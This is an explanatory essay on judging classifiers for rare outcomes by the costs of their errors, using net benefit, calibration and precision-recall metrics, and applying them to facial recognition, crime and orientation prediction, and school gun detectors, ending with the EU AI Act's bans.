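A good prospective test gives reliable counts of correct and false flags, but whether anyone should use the program also depends on how bad a false flag is compared with a missed case. Accuracy treats the two as equally bad. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that in criminal sentencing this would equate wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. They had a language model review 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences and found that accuracy was still the most common measure for programs that sort cases into two classes at two of the three conferences.

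### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a program gives a man a probability *p* of having the outcome. Flagging him brings a benefit *B* if he has it and a loss *L* if he doesn't, so a flag is worthwhile on average when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*. *Decision curve analysis revisited* rearranges this condition into a threshold probability *t*, above which it makes sense to flag:

*t* = *L* / (*L* + *B*)

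The benefit of a correct flag equals the harm of missing the case, so the threshold depends only on how harmful the two errors are relative to each other. It is 50 percent if they are equally harmful and 10 percent if a missed case is nine times as harmful as a false flag.

Doctors choosing between advanced and conservative surgery for a woman with an ovarian tumour often use the 10 percent threshold, because conservative surgery on a cancer is much worse than advanced surgery on a benign tumour. However, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports that clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5 to 40 percent.

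With accusations, wrongly flagging someone is usually a worse error than missing someone. The 18th-century English jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Treating a wrongful accusation as ten times as bad as a miss gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 91 percent. The civil standard of "more likely than not" corresponds to 50 percent. US law has no agreed figure for how likely a future crime must be to justify detaining someone before trial, according to legal research cited in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*.

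Researchers often avoid deciding how bad each kind of error is by choosing the threshold that gives the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. Van Calster and colleagues object that this amounts to using the base rate as the threshold. At Wu and Zhang's base rate of 0.36 percent, it would mean counting one missed criminal as being as bad as 277 falsely accused men.

### Net benefit

Net benefit applies the cost ratio to everyone screened. Vickers and Elkin introduced it in 2006 to judge medical tests by the decisions that follow from them, as *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* explains. With *n* people screened:

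net benefit = TP / *n* − (FP / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

The last factor is the weight given to a false flag relative to a correct flag. It is 1 at a threshold of 50 percent and one ninth at 10 percent.

A program has to do better than two policies that need no program at all. Flagging nobody always has a net benefit of zero. Flagging everybody has a net benefit of:

base rate − (1 − base rate) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

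Wu and Zhang's rates give 320 correct flags and 6,975 false ones per 100,000 men. The table compares the program with both policies. Net benefit is measured in correct flags per 100,000 men.

| Cost of a false accusation, in missed criminals | Threshold | Program | Flag everybody | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | −69,430 | −996,040 | Flag nobody |
| 1 | 50% | −6,655 | −99,280 | Flag nobody |
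| 1/9 | 10% | −455 | −10,711 | Flag nobody |
| 1/22 | 4.3% | About 0 | −4,169 | Program and flagging nobody tie |
| 1/99 | 1% | 250 | −646 | Program |
| 1/2,500 | 0.04% | 317 | 320 | Flag everybody |

If a false accusation is as bad as a missed criminal, using the program is as bad as falsely accusing 6,655 men and catching no one. It does as well as flagging nobody only for someone who accepts about 22 false accusations for each correct one. Wu and Zhang themselves call its accuracy "far below any minimum standard" for practical use.

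Net benefit is zero when TP equals FP × *t* / (1 − *t*), which rearranges to *t* = TP / (TP + FP), the program's precision. A program is therefore better than flagging nobody only if its precision is higher than the threshold probability. If a program's precision is 4.39 percent, a reader can reject it from that figure alone for any use with a higher threshold probability.

Net benefit has to be calculated with the base rate of the crowd being screened. On Wu and Zhang's own photographs, the program looks very useful, with a net benefit of about 31,000 per 100,000 men when a false positive counts as much as a missed criminal. At a base rate of 10 percent, which may be closer to the share of men with any criminal record, the net benefit falls to 2,600 with the same weighting. It falls to −54,100 with Blackstone's ratio, which counts a false positive as ten times as bad as a missed criminal.

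These results assume one threshold, and a stricter one would do better. Under the normal-curve assumption, a program with Wu and Zhang's AUC of 0.954 and the best threshold when both kinds of error count equally would flag about 44 of the 360 criminals and 19 other men. Its net benefit would be about 25 per 100,000, slightly better than flagging nobody. But its false-positive rate would have to be about 0.02 percent, far too low to confirm with Wu and Zhang's test, and the calculation assumes their AUC is accurate despite the source confound.

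### Turning a score into a probability

A threshold of 50 or 91 percent makes sense only if the program's score is a real probability. Researchers often train on equal numbers of people with and without the outcome, because a program learns little about an outcome from only a few examples. Its scores are then right for a group in which half the people have the outcome, but much too high when the outcome is rare.

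The correction is simplest in odds. The odds that a score expresses combine the odds of the outcome in the training data with the evidence in the photograph. Dividing by the training odds leaves only the evidence, and multiplying by the odds in the crowd gives the right answer for the crowd:

corrected odds = score odds × (odds in the crowd / odds in the training data)

A score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. If the training data were balanced and 1 percent of the crowd has the outcome, the corrected odds are 19 × 1/99, or about 0.19, a probability of 16 percent.

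| Score after balanced training | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 31% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.95 | 68% | 16% | 1.9% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

Many programs flag anyone with a score above 0.5 by default. At a base rate of 1 percent, an uncorrected score of 0.5 corresponds to a 1 percent probability of the outcome, so the default flags people who almost certainly don't have it. That would be reasonable only if a missed case were 99 times as bad as a false flag. To flag only people who are more likely than not to have the outcome, the user would have to raise the threshold to 0.99.

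The correction doesn't make the program any better at telling people apart. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* includes a proof that rescaling scores without changing people's order leaves the available pairs of sensitivity and false-positive rate unchanged. The top 100 men on a list are the same before and after the correction, so the same number of them are innocent. The correction only helps the user decide how far down the list to go.

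It also assumes that the scores were accurate probabilities for the training population, which is often untrue. A program is calibrated if, among the people to whom it gives a probability of 16 percent, about 16 percent have the outcome. Neural networks are often overconfident, with scores too close to 0 and 1. You can't detect this from the AUC. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, built three sets of probabilities with the same AUC of 0.825 but calibration slopes of 2.08, 1.04 and 0.52. The slope is the number you multiply the logarithm of the odds by to correct the spread of the probabilities, so it should be 1. With a slope of 0.52 and no other error, people given a score of 95 percent would have an 82 percent chance of the outcome.

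Van Calster and colleagues tested a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of the 894 women in the test, 434 had cancer. The model's AUC was 0.91, the same as the best-known figure for predicting from men's faces whether they are gay, but there were 23 percent more cancers than it predicted. The relative harms of false positives and missed cancers implied a threshold of 10 percent, but because the model's probabilities were too low, a threshold of 6 percent gave the least total harm.

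They then recalibrated the model by fitting a formula that converts its old probabilities into ones that match the outcomes. The probabilities improved, but accuracy at the 10 percent threshold got worse, so someone judging by accuracy would have kept the old probabilities. Accuracy fell because more women were above the threshold, and the model flagged more benign tumours as well as finding more cancers. Accuracy counts each of those false positives as much as a missed cancer, although a 10 percent threshold implies that it should count a ninth as much.

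### Summary metrics for rare outcomes

Researchers usually compare programs before anyone has decided how serious each kind of error is, so they rely on metrics that summarise performance over many thresholds, or on F1, which combines precision and sensitivity in one number. Both omit information that matters when the outcome is rare.

| Metric | What it summarises | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
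| AUC, the area under the ROC curve | Sensitivity against false-positive rate, at all thresholds | The base rate, and so the share of flags that are false |
| Partial AUC | The same curve, up to a chosen false-positive rate | The base rate, which determines whether the chosen limit is strict enough |
| Precision-recall curve and its area | Precision against sensitivity, at all thresholds | People correctly left alone, and precision at any base rate but the test sample's |
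| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), at one threshold | People correctly left alone, and any difference in cost between the two errors |

F1 is the easiest metric to dismiss. If a program screens a crowd containing 1,000 offenders and flags 900 of them along with 8,100 innocent people, its F1 is 0.18. A second program that flags 100 of the offenders and 11 innocent people has the same F1. If flagging an innocent person is as bad as missing an offender, the first program is far worse than flagging nobody, while the second is better. Van Calster and colleagues judged 32 metrics on whether they reward correct probabilities and whether they either handle misclassification costs properly or leave them out altogether. Only F1 failed on both counts, and they reached the same conclusion in the published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025).

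The choice between the ROC and precision-recall curves is more contested. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that readers misinterpret specificity when negatives far outnumber positives. As the outcome becomes rarer, the precision-recall curve falls but the ROC curve doesn't change. They also point out that a program that guesses at random has an area under the precision-recall curve equal to the base rate, so readers need the base rate to interpret the area.

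Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (*The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, 2024) reply that the ROC curve's stability is an advantage. They simulated three classifiers of different quality on 10,000 cases, with one positive for every 1, 9 or 99 negatives, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. The AUC stayed the same at every ratio, while the area under the precision-recall curve changed drastically. Subtracting the base rate from that area, or dividing by it, did not remove the effect. Researchers therefore can't use the precision-recall area to fairly compare programs tested on samples with different base rates.

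This is a practical problem for photographs of faces because many test samples are balanced. The next table gives points on the precision-recall curve of a program with an AUC of 0.91, under the normal-curve assumption.

| Sensitivity | Precision in a balanced test | Precision, base rate 7% | Precision, base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | 83% | 40% |
| 50% | 95% | 57% | 15% |
| 80% | 85% | 29% | 5% |

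If Wang and Kosinski had published a precision-recall curve from their balanced sample, it would have looked like the second column and misled readers at least as badly as the AUC did. The curve is useful only if the sample has the right base rate or someone recalculates the curve with Bayes' rule.

Saito and Rehmsmeier argue more convincingly that two programs can have the same AUC even though one puts far more true cases among its highest scores. With a rare outcome, those are the only scores anyone can act on. Richardson and colleagues propose the partial AUC for this situation, with the false-positive rate limited to 10 percent. At a base rate of 0.36 percent, that limit would allow 9,964 false accusations per 100,000 men for at most 360 correct ones. Van Calster and colleagues reject the partial AUC because the tolerable false-positive rate depends on the base rate and the sensitivity,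 so weighing the harms of the errors doesn't give a fixed limit.

### Which mistakes a metric rewards fixing

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when researchers use a metric to choose between programs. It proves that the areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves can both be calculated from an average of the false-positive rate over thresholds set at the scores of the true cases. For the precision-recall area, each false-positive rate is first divided by the share of all people who score above that threshold. This share is small at high thresholds, so mistakes among the highest-scoring people count for much more.

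Suppose a program ranks ten people, and those in second and fifth place have the outcome. Swapping either first and second place or fourth and fifth corrects one mistake. The precision-recall area below is the average precision, which is the mean of the precision at the rank of each person who has the outcome.

| Ranking | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original (true cases 2nd and 5th) | 0.75 | 0.45 |
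| Top mistake corrected (1st and 5th) | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Lower mistake corrected (2nd and 4th) | 0.81 | 0.50 |

McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the AUC and the precision-recall area should depend on the consequences of each kind of error, and that a rare outcome alone is no reason to prefer either metric. They recommend the AUC when missed cases are the main concern, as in cancer screening, because ranking mistakes among low-scoring cases then matter most. They recommend the precision-recall area when false positives are much worse than missed cases, as when a company selects a few molecules for expensive drug trials.

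McDermott and colleagues also object that optimizing the precision-recall area can favor groups with higher base rates. Correcting mistakes near the top of the list raises the area most, and most of those mistakes are in the group with the higher base rate because its members tend to have higher scores. The researchers simulated two groups with base rates of 5 and 1 percent. When they repeatedly adjusted the scores to raise the AUC, the ranking improved in both groups. Raising the precision-recall area instead improved the ranking mainly in the group with the 5 percent base rate, and in the more realistic version of the experiment, the ranking got worse in the other group.

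The evidence from real data is weaker. Across four standard datasets, the results were mixed where the two groups had similar base rates, and the bias towards the group with the higher base rate was mild where the rates differed more. The proof also assumes that the program is perfectly calibrated for the group with the lower base rate. The risk is still relevant to predicting crime. False positives do serious harm there, which favours the precision-recall area, but arrest rates differ between groups, which counts against it. It would be safer to count false accusations separately for each group than to choose between the two areas.

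McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers that repeated the claim that the precision-recall area is better for rare outcomes. Of them, 167 cited no source for it, and 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. Despite their criticism, *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) still warns that the AUC can be deceptive when one class is much larger, because many false positives can still give a low false-positive rate. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both the AUC and the precision-recall area. It limits the share of flags that may be false and looks for the highest sensitivity within that limit, which is closer to what a user who fears false accusations would want.

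*Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction* argues for reporting the precision-recall area alongside the AUC. The programs had to detect HER2, a marker that guides treatment, in images of breast tumours, and about 21 percent of the slides were positive. Their AUCs of 0.71 to 0.74 looked passable, but their precision-recall areas were only 0.41 to 0.45, and at the default threshold they found only 7 to 8 percent of the positive cases. The last figure is the most worrying, but a lower threshold would have found more cases without changing either area.

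Most of the disagreement disappears once comparing how well programs rank people is separated from judging whether a program is useful. The AUC is a reasonable measure for the comparison, and Van Calster and colleagues see no grounds for calling it misleading. But they add that no AUC is high enough to show that a program is useful. To judge usefulness, they recommend a calibration plot and the net benefit. Flores and colleagues show that if the user has a fixed capacity, such as staff to follow up 100 people, precision among the top 100 ranks programs in the same order as net benefit does.

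### When the costs have no common scale

Many people will object that nobody can say how many missed criminals are as bad as one false accusation. Even in medicine, *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* says that the gain from a correct decision and the loss from a wrong one are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure.

Errors are also harder to justify when the prediction is an accusation, because any benefit goes to people other than the man whom the police wrongly suspect. A woman who has unnecessarily extensive surgery for a benign tumour, by contrast, took that risk to improve her own chance of surviving a cancer. Someone who believes that benefits to others can never justify harming an innocent person will reject every cost ratio, set the threshold at 100 percent, and accept no program that makes errors.

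That position is consistent, but it leads to flagging nobody. Anyone who flags people has accepted some ratio, even if they haven't stated it. Using Wu and Zhang's program at its published threshold makes sense only if a false accusation is less than 1/22 as bad as a missed criminal, and the program's supporters would have to defend that figure.

People who disagree about the ratio can still agree about a program if they see its results over a range of ratios. A decision curve shows these results by plotting net benefit against the threshold. At a base rate of 0.36 percent, a person who considers the two errors equally bad and a follower of Blackstone would both reject Wu and Zhang's program. They would also both reject it at 1 percent, where it breaks even only for someone willing to accept about 8 false accusations for each correct one. At 10 percent, that number falls to 0.7, so the first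 person would accept the program and the second would not.

The range of thresholds can also change which model looks best. US guidelines have recommended the drug tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer in women whose estimated risk is above 1.66 percent or, more recently, 3 percent. Flores and colleagues compared four models of that risk. One that they had tuned to a threshold of 2 percent had the worst average score across all possible thresholds, and its AUC was 0.591, against 0.606 for the best. Between 1.66 and 3 percent, though, its errors did about 18 percent less harm than those of the other three. That model is therefore the better choice for decisions about tamoxifen, although the average score and the AUC both favour another.

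Flores and colleagues warn against averaging net benefit itself over such a range of thresholds when people value the harms differently. Prostate cancer patients may agree on the value of survival but disagree about how bad the side effects of treatment are. Men who need the treatment also suffer these side effects, so the value of a correct flag varies between patients, but the net benefit calculation uses a fixed value. Reading the curve at one threshold at a time avoids the problem.

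A plain count can help readers who distrust cost ratios. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* proposes telling judges how many flagged people they would have to detain to prevent one violent offence. This number is one divided by the precision, and would be 23 for Wu and Zhang's program.

### Whose costs count

The acceptable ratio of false positives to true positives also depends on who sets it. At a base rate of 3.2 percent, the measure based on looking at faces in the study of autism screening from videos of infants would correctly flag about 24 of every 1,000 children and wrongly flag about 194. Many parents might accept eight unnecessary assessments for each autistic child found early, but a clinic with a long waiting list might not, since each unnecessary assessment delays another child's diagnosis.

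For sexual orientation, the net benefit formula can be wrong because it counts every correct flag as a benefit. A government that persecutes gay people would also count correct flags as benefits. But every flag harms the men on its list, gay or straight, so for them the net benefit is negative at every threshold, and a more accurate program would be worse for gay men.

An overall gain can also hide a loss for one group. Suppose a program makes 100 correct and 50 false accusations in one neighbourhood, and 40 correct and 80 false ones in another. If each false accusation cancels out one correct one, the city has a net gain of 10, but the second neighbourhood has a net loss of 40. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* describes one way this can happen with scores that count a person's past contacts with the police. Innocent people accumulate more contacts where policing is heavier, so more of them exceed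 the threshold even if offending is equally common in both places.

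## Count the false positives a system produces in use

A ratio such as ten missed criminals for one false accusation is hard to apply without knowing how many alerts a system produces in a day and what happens to the people it flags. A false-positive rate that looks negligible in a test can produce enough false alerts in use to keep a team of officers busy. Those alerts may flag many people once each, or the same few people every day.

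### A day's alerts

Suppose cameras at a station scan 100,000 faces a day, and the police are looking for 10 of the people who pass. The program has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. It flags 9 of the 10, along with about 100 of the other 99,990. Its precision is therefore about 8 percent, and it produces about 36,500 false alerts a year.

British police work to roughly that rate. Live facial recognition compares passing faces with a watchlist of people the police want to find. The College of Policing suggests a false-positive rate below 1 in 1,000 for most such operations, according to the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). The Home Office also aimed for 0.1 percent when it tried the technology at the port of Holyhead in November 2025, as Biometric Update's *No false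 alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* reports. The system scanned about 7,500 faces and gave no false alerts, so by the 3/*n* rule its true false-positive rate was probably below 0.04 percent. Even at 0.04 percent, the imaginary station would get 40 false alerts a day.

Most agencies have a person check each alert before anyone acts on it. The table shows how different reviewers would filter the station's 109 daily alerts if each reviewer kept 95 percent of the correct ones.

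| | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Reviewer who dismisses 90% of false alerts | 8.6 | 10 | 46% |
| Reviewer who dismisses 30% of false alerts | 8.6 | 70 | 11% |
| Two checks in a row, each dismissing 90% | 8.1 | 1 | 89% |

The second row is a large improvement, and sensitivity falls only slightly, from 90 to 85.5 percent. The last row is better still, but its figures hold only if the second check makes its mistakes independently of the first.

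### What the reviewer can see

A reviewer who has only the program's two pictures will probably be closer to the third row. The false alerts are the 100 faces out of 100,000 that looked most like someone on the list, so the reviewer sees only the hardest cases. Poor light or a blurred watchlist photograph that caused the program's error may also mislead a person. Dismissing 90 percent of false alerts usually requires evidence the program did not have.

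An officer can check a face match against the man's documents or fingerprints. But no document shows that a man will not commit a crime, and searching him and finding nothing doesn't disprove the prediction, because it concerned the future. For sexual orientation, the only further evidence is usually the man's own word, and where the law punishes homosexuality, whoever is questioning him will give little weight to his denial.

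The reviewer can then only look at the face again, which adds very little. Human judges in Wang and Kosinski's study had an AUC of 0.61 for men. Under the normal-curve assumption, a judge of that skill who kept 95 percent of the gay men would dismiss only about 11 percent of the straight ones. On the list of 100 men, 47 of whom are gay, this would raise precision from 47 to 49 percent, and only if the judge's mistakes were unrelated to the program's.

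### The same face every day

If the same 100,000 commuters each pass a station's cameras once a day on 250 working days a year, a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent produces 25,000 false alerts a year. If the errors are independent from one pass to the next, about 22,000 people are flagged at least once, and hardly anyone more than twice. But if the errors come from something fixed, such as a resemblance to a wanted man, the program flags the same 100 people every working day. Both cases produce about 100 false alerts a day, so the daily count doesn't distinguish them.

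Evidence from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, is closer to the second case. It tested a program made by Corsight on video of 401 people, mostly hired extras, whom researchers asked to walk past police cameras ten times each. With a watchlist of 180,000 faces, the program's false-positive rate was about 1 in 570, which implies about seven false alerts if everyone completed the walks. Only three people set off the false alerts, which would almost never happen if the errors were independent.

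Police often bring facial recognition cameras back to the same streets. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log of every use of live facial recognition by London's main police force, lists a shopping street in Croydon on 30 days between January and mid-October. The force also tried fixed cameras in Croydon from October 2025 to March 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*, they scanned 470,000 people and gave one false alert. Croydon has about 390,000 residents, so that total very likely counts many people more than once. A shop worker who resembles a man on the watchlist has a much higher risk of a false alert than the average person scanned.

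The police could give the program a list of known false matches to ignore. But they would then have to keep innocent people's faces on file, and they present the immediate deletion of such data as a safeguard. They could instead replace the watchlist picture that causes the false matches.

A program said to recognise criminals has no such picture to replace. If it relies on the distance between a man's eyes, it will give him a similar score at every camera that uses it, so photographing him again won't clear him.

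### From Cardiff in 2017 to London in 2026

Live facial recognition looks for known people rather than hidden traits, but it is the best-documented case of using software to search crowds for rare targets. South Wales Police used it in June 2017 at the Champions League football final in Cardiff, when about 170,000 people were in the city. It gave 2,470 alerts, of which 2,297 were wrong, according to BBC News' *2,000 wrongly matched with possible criminals at Champions League*. The force blamed poor-quality images from UEFA and other agencies (Police Professional, *Facial recognition proves 'more than a match'*), and its chief constable said that nobody was wrongly arrested.

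Results in London are now very different. The Met's log for 6 January to 16 October 2026 covers 295 deployments. Its rows add up to about 4.65 million faces, 2,878 alerts and 17 confirmed false alerts. The next table compares these counts with earlier ones. The 2024–25 figures combine data from the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) with the number of alerts from Jacques's *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (2025). The Australian counts come from *Facial recognition in Australia*, on the news site Radar Digital, and are less certain than the official ones.

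| Deployment | Faces | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | False share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff, June 2017 | About 170,000 | 2,470 | 2,297 | 1.4% | 93% |
| Oxford Circus, London, February 2020 | 8,600 | 8 | 7 | 0.08% | 87.5% |
| London, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| London, January to October 2026 | 4.65 million | 2,878 | 17 | 0.0004% | 0.6% |
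| Australian police trial, 2026 | 1.38 million | 292 | 9 | 0.0007% | 3.1% |

The Cardiff rate per face is rough because it uses the number of people in the city rather than the number who passed a camera.

The last two columns are the subject of a long argument. Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group that publicised the Oxford Circus figures, divides false alerts by all alerts. It accuses the Met of overstating the technology's accuracy by dividing them by all faces seen. The Met's method gives a passer-by's risk of being falsely flagged, which was about 1 in 1,200 at Oxford Circus. An officer who receives an alert needs to know what share of alerts are wrong, which was seven out of eight there, and a police force that publishes only the passer-by's risk leaves this out.

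The choice matters less for the Met today because both numbers are low. Its precision is about 99 percent, compared with 8 percent at the hypothetical station, because it gets about 0.4 false alerts per 100,000 faces instead of 100. It also finds more people, with about 60 alerts per 100,000 faces.

These figures have some weaknesses. The log lists about 50 alerts as true but unconfirmed, and if all of them were wrong, the false share would be about 2 percent. The log also understates the false alert rate in Uxbridge on 1 October a hundredfold. There was one false alert among 12,308 faces, which is 0.008 percent, but the log lists 0.00008 percent. A claim in the South East Londoner that the false share of alerts fell by 99.36 percent between 2020 and 2025 relies on a 2020 figure that seems to rest on only eight alerts, since it is 87.5 percent, the same as at Oxford Circus.

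### What changed after Cardiff

The AI Incident Database records that South Wales Police used NeoFace Watch, made by the Japanese company NEC. NEC also supplies the Met (Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*), but the software has had nine years of development.

The Met's watchlists mostly hold between 17,000 and 19,000 faces. The system compares each passer-by with everyone on the list, so a longer list creates more chances for a false match. The National Physical Laboratory treats the false-positive rate as proportional to the list's length, as long as the rate is small. Corsight's program had a false-positive rate of 1 in 5,700 with 18,000 faces on the list and 1 in 57,000 with 1,800.

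False alerts per face fell more than 3,000-fold, and most of that improvement must have come from something other than the length of the watchlist, such as better software, better pictures or a stricter threshold. BBC News put the custody pictures available to South Wales Police at about 500,000. If the program searched all of them, the Met's shorter list would explain only a 28-fold fall. But the list in Cardiff may have been much shorter. In a later case about the force's deployments in 2017 and 2018, the Court of Appeal recorded watchlists of 400 to 800 people. If the list at the final was similar, the Met's longer one should have increased false alerts per face.

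The threshold can have a large effect on the false-positive rate. In tests of Corsight's program with 18,000 faces on the list and a threshold of 50, at least one demographic group had a false-positive rate above 1 in 1,000. At 55 the overall rate was 1 in 5,700. At 61 there were no false alerts among the test subjects, even with 180,000 faces on the list. These thresholds can't be compared with the 0.64 the Met used in every deployment in the log, because Corsight's program uses a different scale.

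A stricter threshold also makes the system miss more of the people the police want. The log omits these misses, because nobody records a wanted person who walks past unnoticed. At a threshold of 55, Corsight's program recognised 89 percent of the people it should have. The participants walked past on bright days and had been told not to look down at their phones, so people in an ordinary crowd could be harder to recognise.

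A deployment can produce few false alerts and still not be useful. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at railway stations in a trial that cost £320,000. The trial produced one false match and did not lead directly to any arrests. The fixed cameras in Croydon scanned a similar number of faces, also with one false alert, and the police made more than 170 arrests, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*.

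### Who receives the false alerts

The Met's system wrongly flagged ten people in the year to September 2025, eight of whom were Black, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force said that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant.

Whether that is right depends on who walked past the cameras. Black people make up about 13.5 percent of London's population. If the crowds had the same makeup, chance would produce eight or more Black people among ten about four times in a million. But more than half of the deployments in 2024 were in areas with above-average Black populations, according to the London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026). Computer Weekly gives the share in one of them, Thornton Heath, as 40 percent. Even if every crowd had been like that, the chance would be only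 about 1 in 80. The Met's reply is plausible only if nearly half of the people scanned were Black. Ten cases are enough to justify looking for a gap, though too few to measure its size.

The watchlist could explain part of the imbalance. If it contains many young Black men, a young Black man who walks past is compared with more faces like his own. He would still be more likely to be stopped, whatever the cause.

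Laboratory tests can measure such gaps with far more faces. Computer Weekly cites a 2019 study of 189 algorithms by NIST, the US standards institute, which found that they misidentified Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. But the study also found that some of the most accurate programs for searching a list had gaps too small to detect.

The National Physical Laboratory's result for Corsight depends on the threshold. At 50, the differences in false positives between groups were statistically significant, and the laboratory judged the program not equitable with a list of 18,000. At 55, the differences were no longer significant, and it judged the program equitable. But only three people had a false alert at 55, two of them Black and one Asian, so few that a test could hardly detect a difference between groups. A police force needs either a much larger test or a count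 of false alerts by group over several years to find out whether its system treats groups equally.

### Guns on school cameras

Camera-based gun detectors search video for the shape of a firearm. Their alerts, like face matches, can be checked on the spot, but the check may involve armed police.

On 20 October 2025, an Omnilert system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, raised an alert over a 16-year-old student who had been eating a bag of crisps after football practice. Police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed and searched him, and found no weapon. The school district's security staff had already reviewed and cancelled the alert, but the principal did not know this and reported it to the school's police officer, who called for support. Omnilert said the process had worked as intended.

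The review itself had worked, since the staff recognised the mistake. A log of reviewers' decisions would have listed the alert as a false positive that a human caught. To measure the harm, a school district has to count the alerts that reach the police, including cancelled ones.

Human reviewers can make the same mistake as the program. In December 2025, a Florida middle school went into lockdown after a system from another company, ZeroEyes, flagged a student who was holding a clarinet like a rifle. The company's staff had only the same image to go by when they reviewed the alert and passed it on.

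Gun-detection companies seldom publish counts of their alerts. One official count comes from a different technology, the body scanners that New York police tried at subway stations for 30 days in 2024. In 2,749 scans, the scanners gave 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns. If the knives count as successes, precision was 9 percent.

The ratio of false to correct alerts could be much worse for cameras, because they run all day. If a school district has 7,000 cameras and each gives one false alert a year, the district will get about 39 false alerts every school day. If the system also detects two real guns a year, about 1 alert in 3,500 will be correct. Reviewers who dismissed 99 percent of the false alerts would still pass on 70 a year. The cameras can also miss real guns. In January 2025, an Omnilert system failed to detect the pistol of a student who shot and killed a classmate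 in a Nashville school, because the gun was not clearly visible to a camera.

### The reply that a flag is only a lead

Police forces and vendors answer worries about false positives by saying that an alert only tells an officer where to look. The Metropolitan Police's recent record supports this. Of the ten people wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025, officers spoke to six for less than five minutes each and did not stop the other four. Nobody was arrested because of a false alert. The force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports 12 false alerts and again no wrongful arrests for the calendar year 2025.

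However, officers held Shaun Thompson, one of the claimants in that case, for 30 minutes after a false match, according to the South East Londoner. They demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, and did not accept the several identity documents he showed them as proof of who he was.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches and held him for about 30 hours, after a face-recognition search matched a frame from a shop's security video to his old driving licence. The search report carried a warning that the match was only an investigative lead and not a positive identification. The police then showed a set of photographs to a security contractor, who picked out Williams. They treated this as confirmation of the match, but the contractor had not seen the theft, only the same video.

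The reply therefore works where an independent check exists and officers use it before they act and believe the result. No such check exists for a prediction of crime, so the person flagged can't disprove it.

False matches can also harm people on the watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory points out that a false alert can log someone as present at a place they never visited.

### The reply that an imprecise tool is harmless

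A program that is wrong about most of the people it flags can still be dangerous if its users don't notice the errors or don't care about them. Some critics overlook this possibility when they suggest that such a program is too inaccurate to be dangerous.

Kosinski and Wang give the strongest reason to doubt it. They warn that many countries criminalise same-sex behaviour, that some punish it with death, and that gay people also suffer abuse from neighbours and their own families. In such a place, the 53 straight men on the list of 100 are in danger along with the 47 gay men. The police may interrogate the straight men, and their families may believe the accusation, which the men have no good way to disprove.

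Low precision makes this harm worse because the program flags more straight men for every gay man it correctly identifies. With one photograph of each man instead of five, about 70 of the 100 men on the list would be straight. The critics are right that poor precision makes the program a bad guide to who is gay, but the danger comes from how people use the list. Even a program that picked men at random could do this kind of damage if the authorities believed its results.

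Kosinski and Wang doubt that privacy law can prevent this, because hackers and foreign intelligence services will not follow it. They conclude that the safety of gay people depends on human rights and tolerant societies. That may be true in the long run, but a law can still stop law-abiding police forces and companies from buying such a program.

### What European law forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act contains a list of prohibited practices that took effect in February 2025. Three of its bans apply to the systems described here.

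| Practice | What the Act forbids | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting crime | Assessing the risk that a person will commit an offence "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits and characteristics | Supporting a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a criminal activity |
| Inferring orientation | Sorting individuals by their biometric data to infer their sex life or sexual orientation, or their race, political opinions, trade union membership or beliefs | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, and categorising biometric data in law enforcement |
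| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Identifying people remotely in real time | Searching for victims of certain crimes and missing people, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in listed serious crimes |

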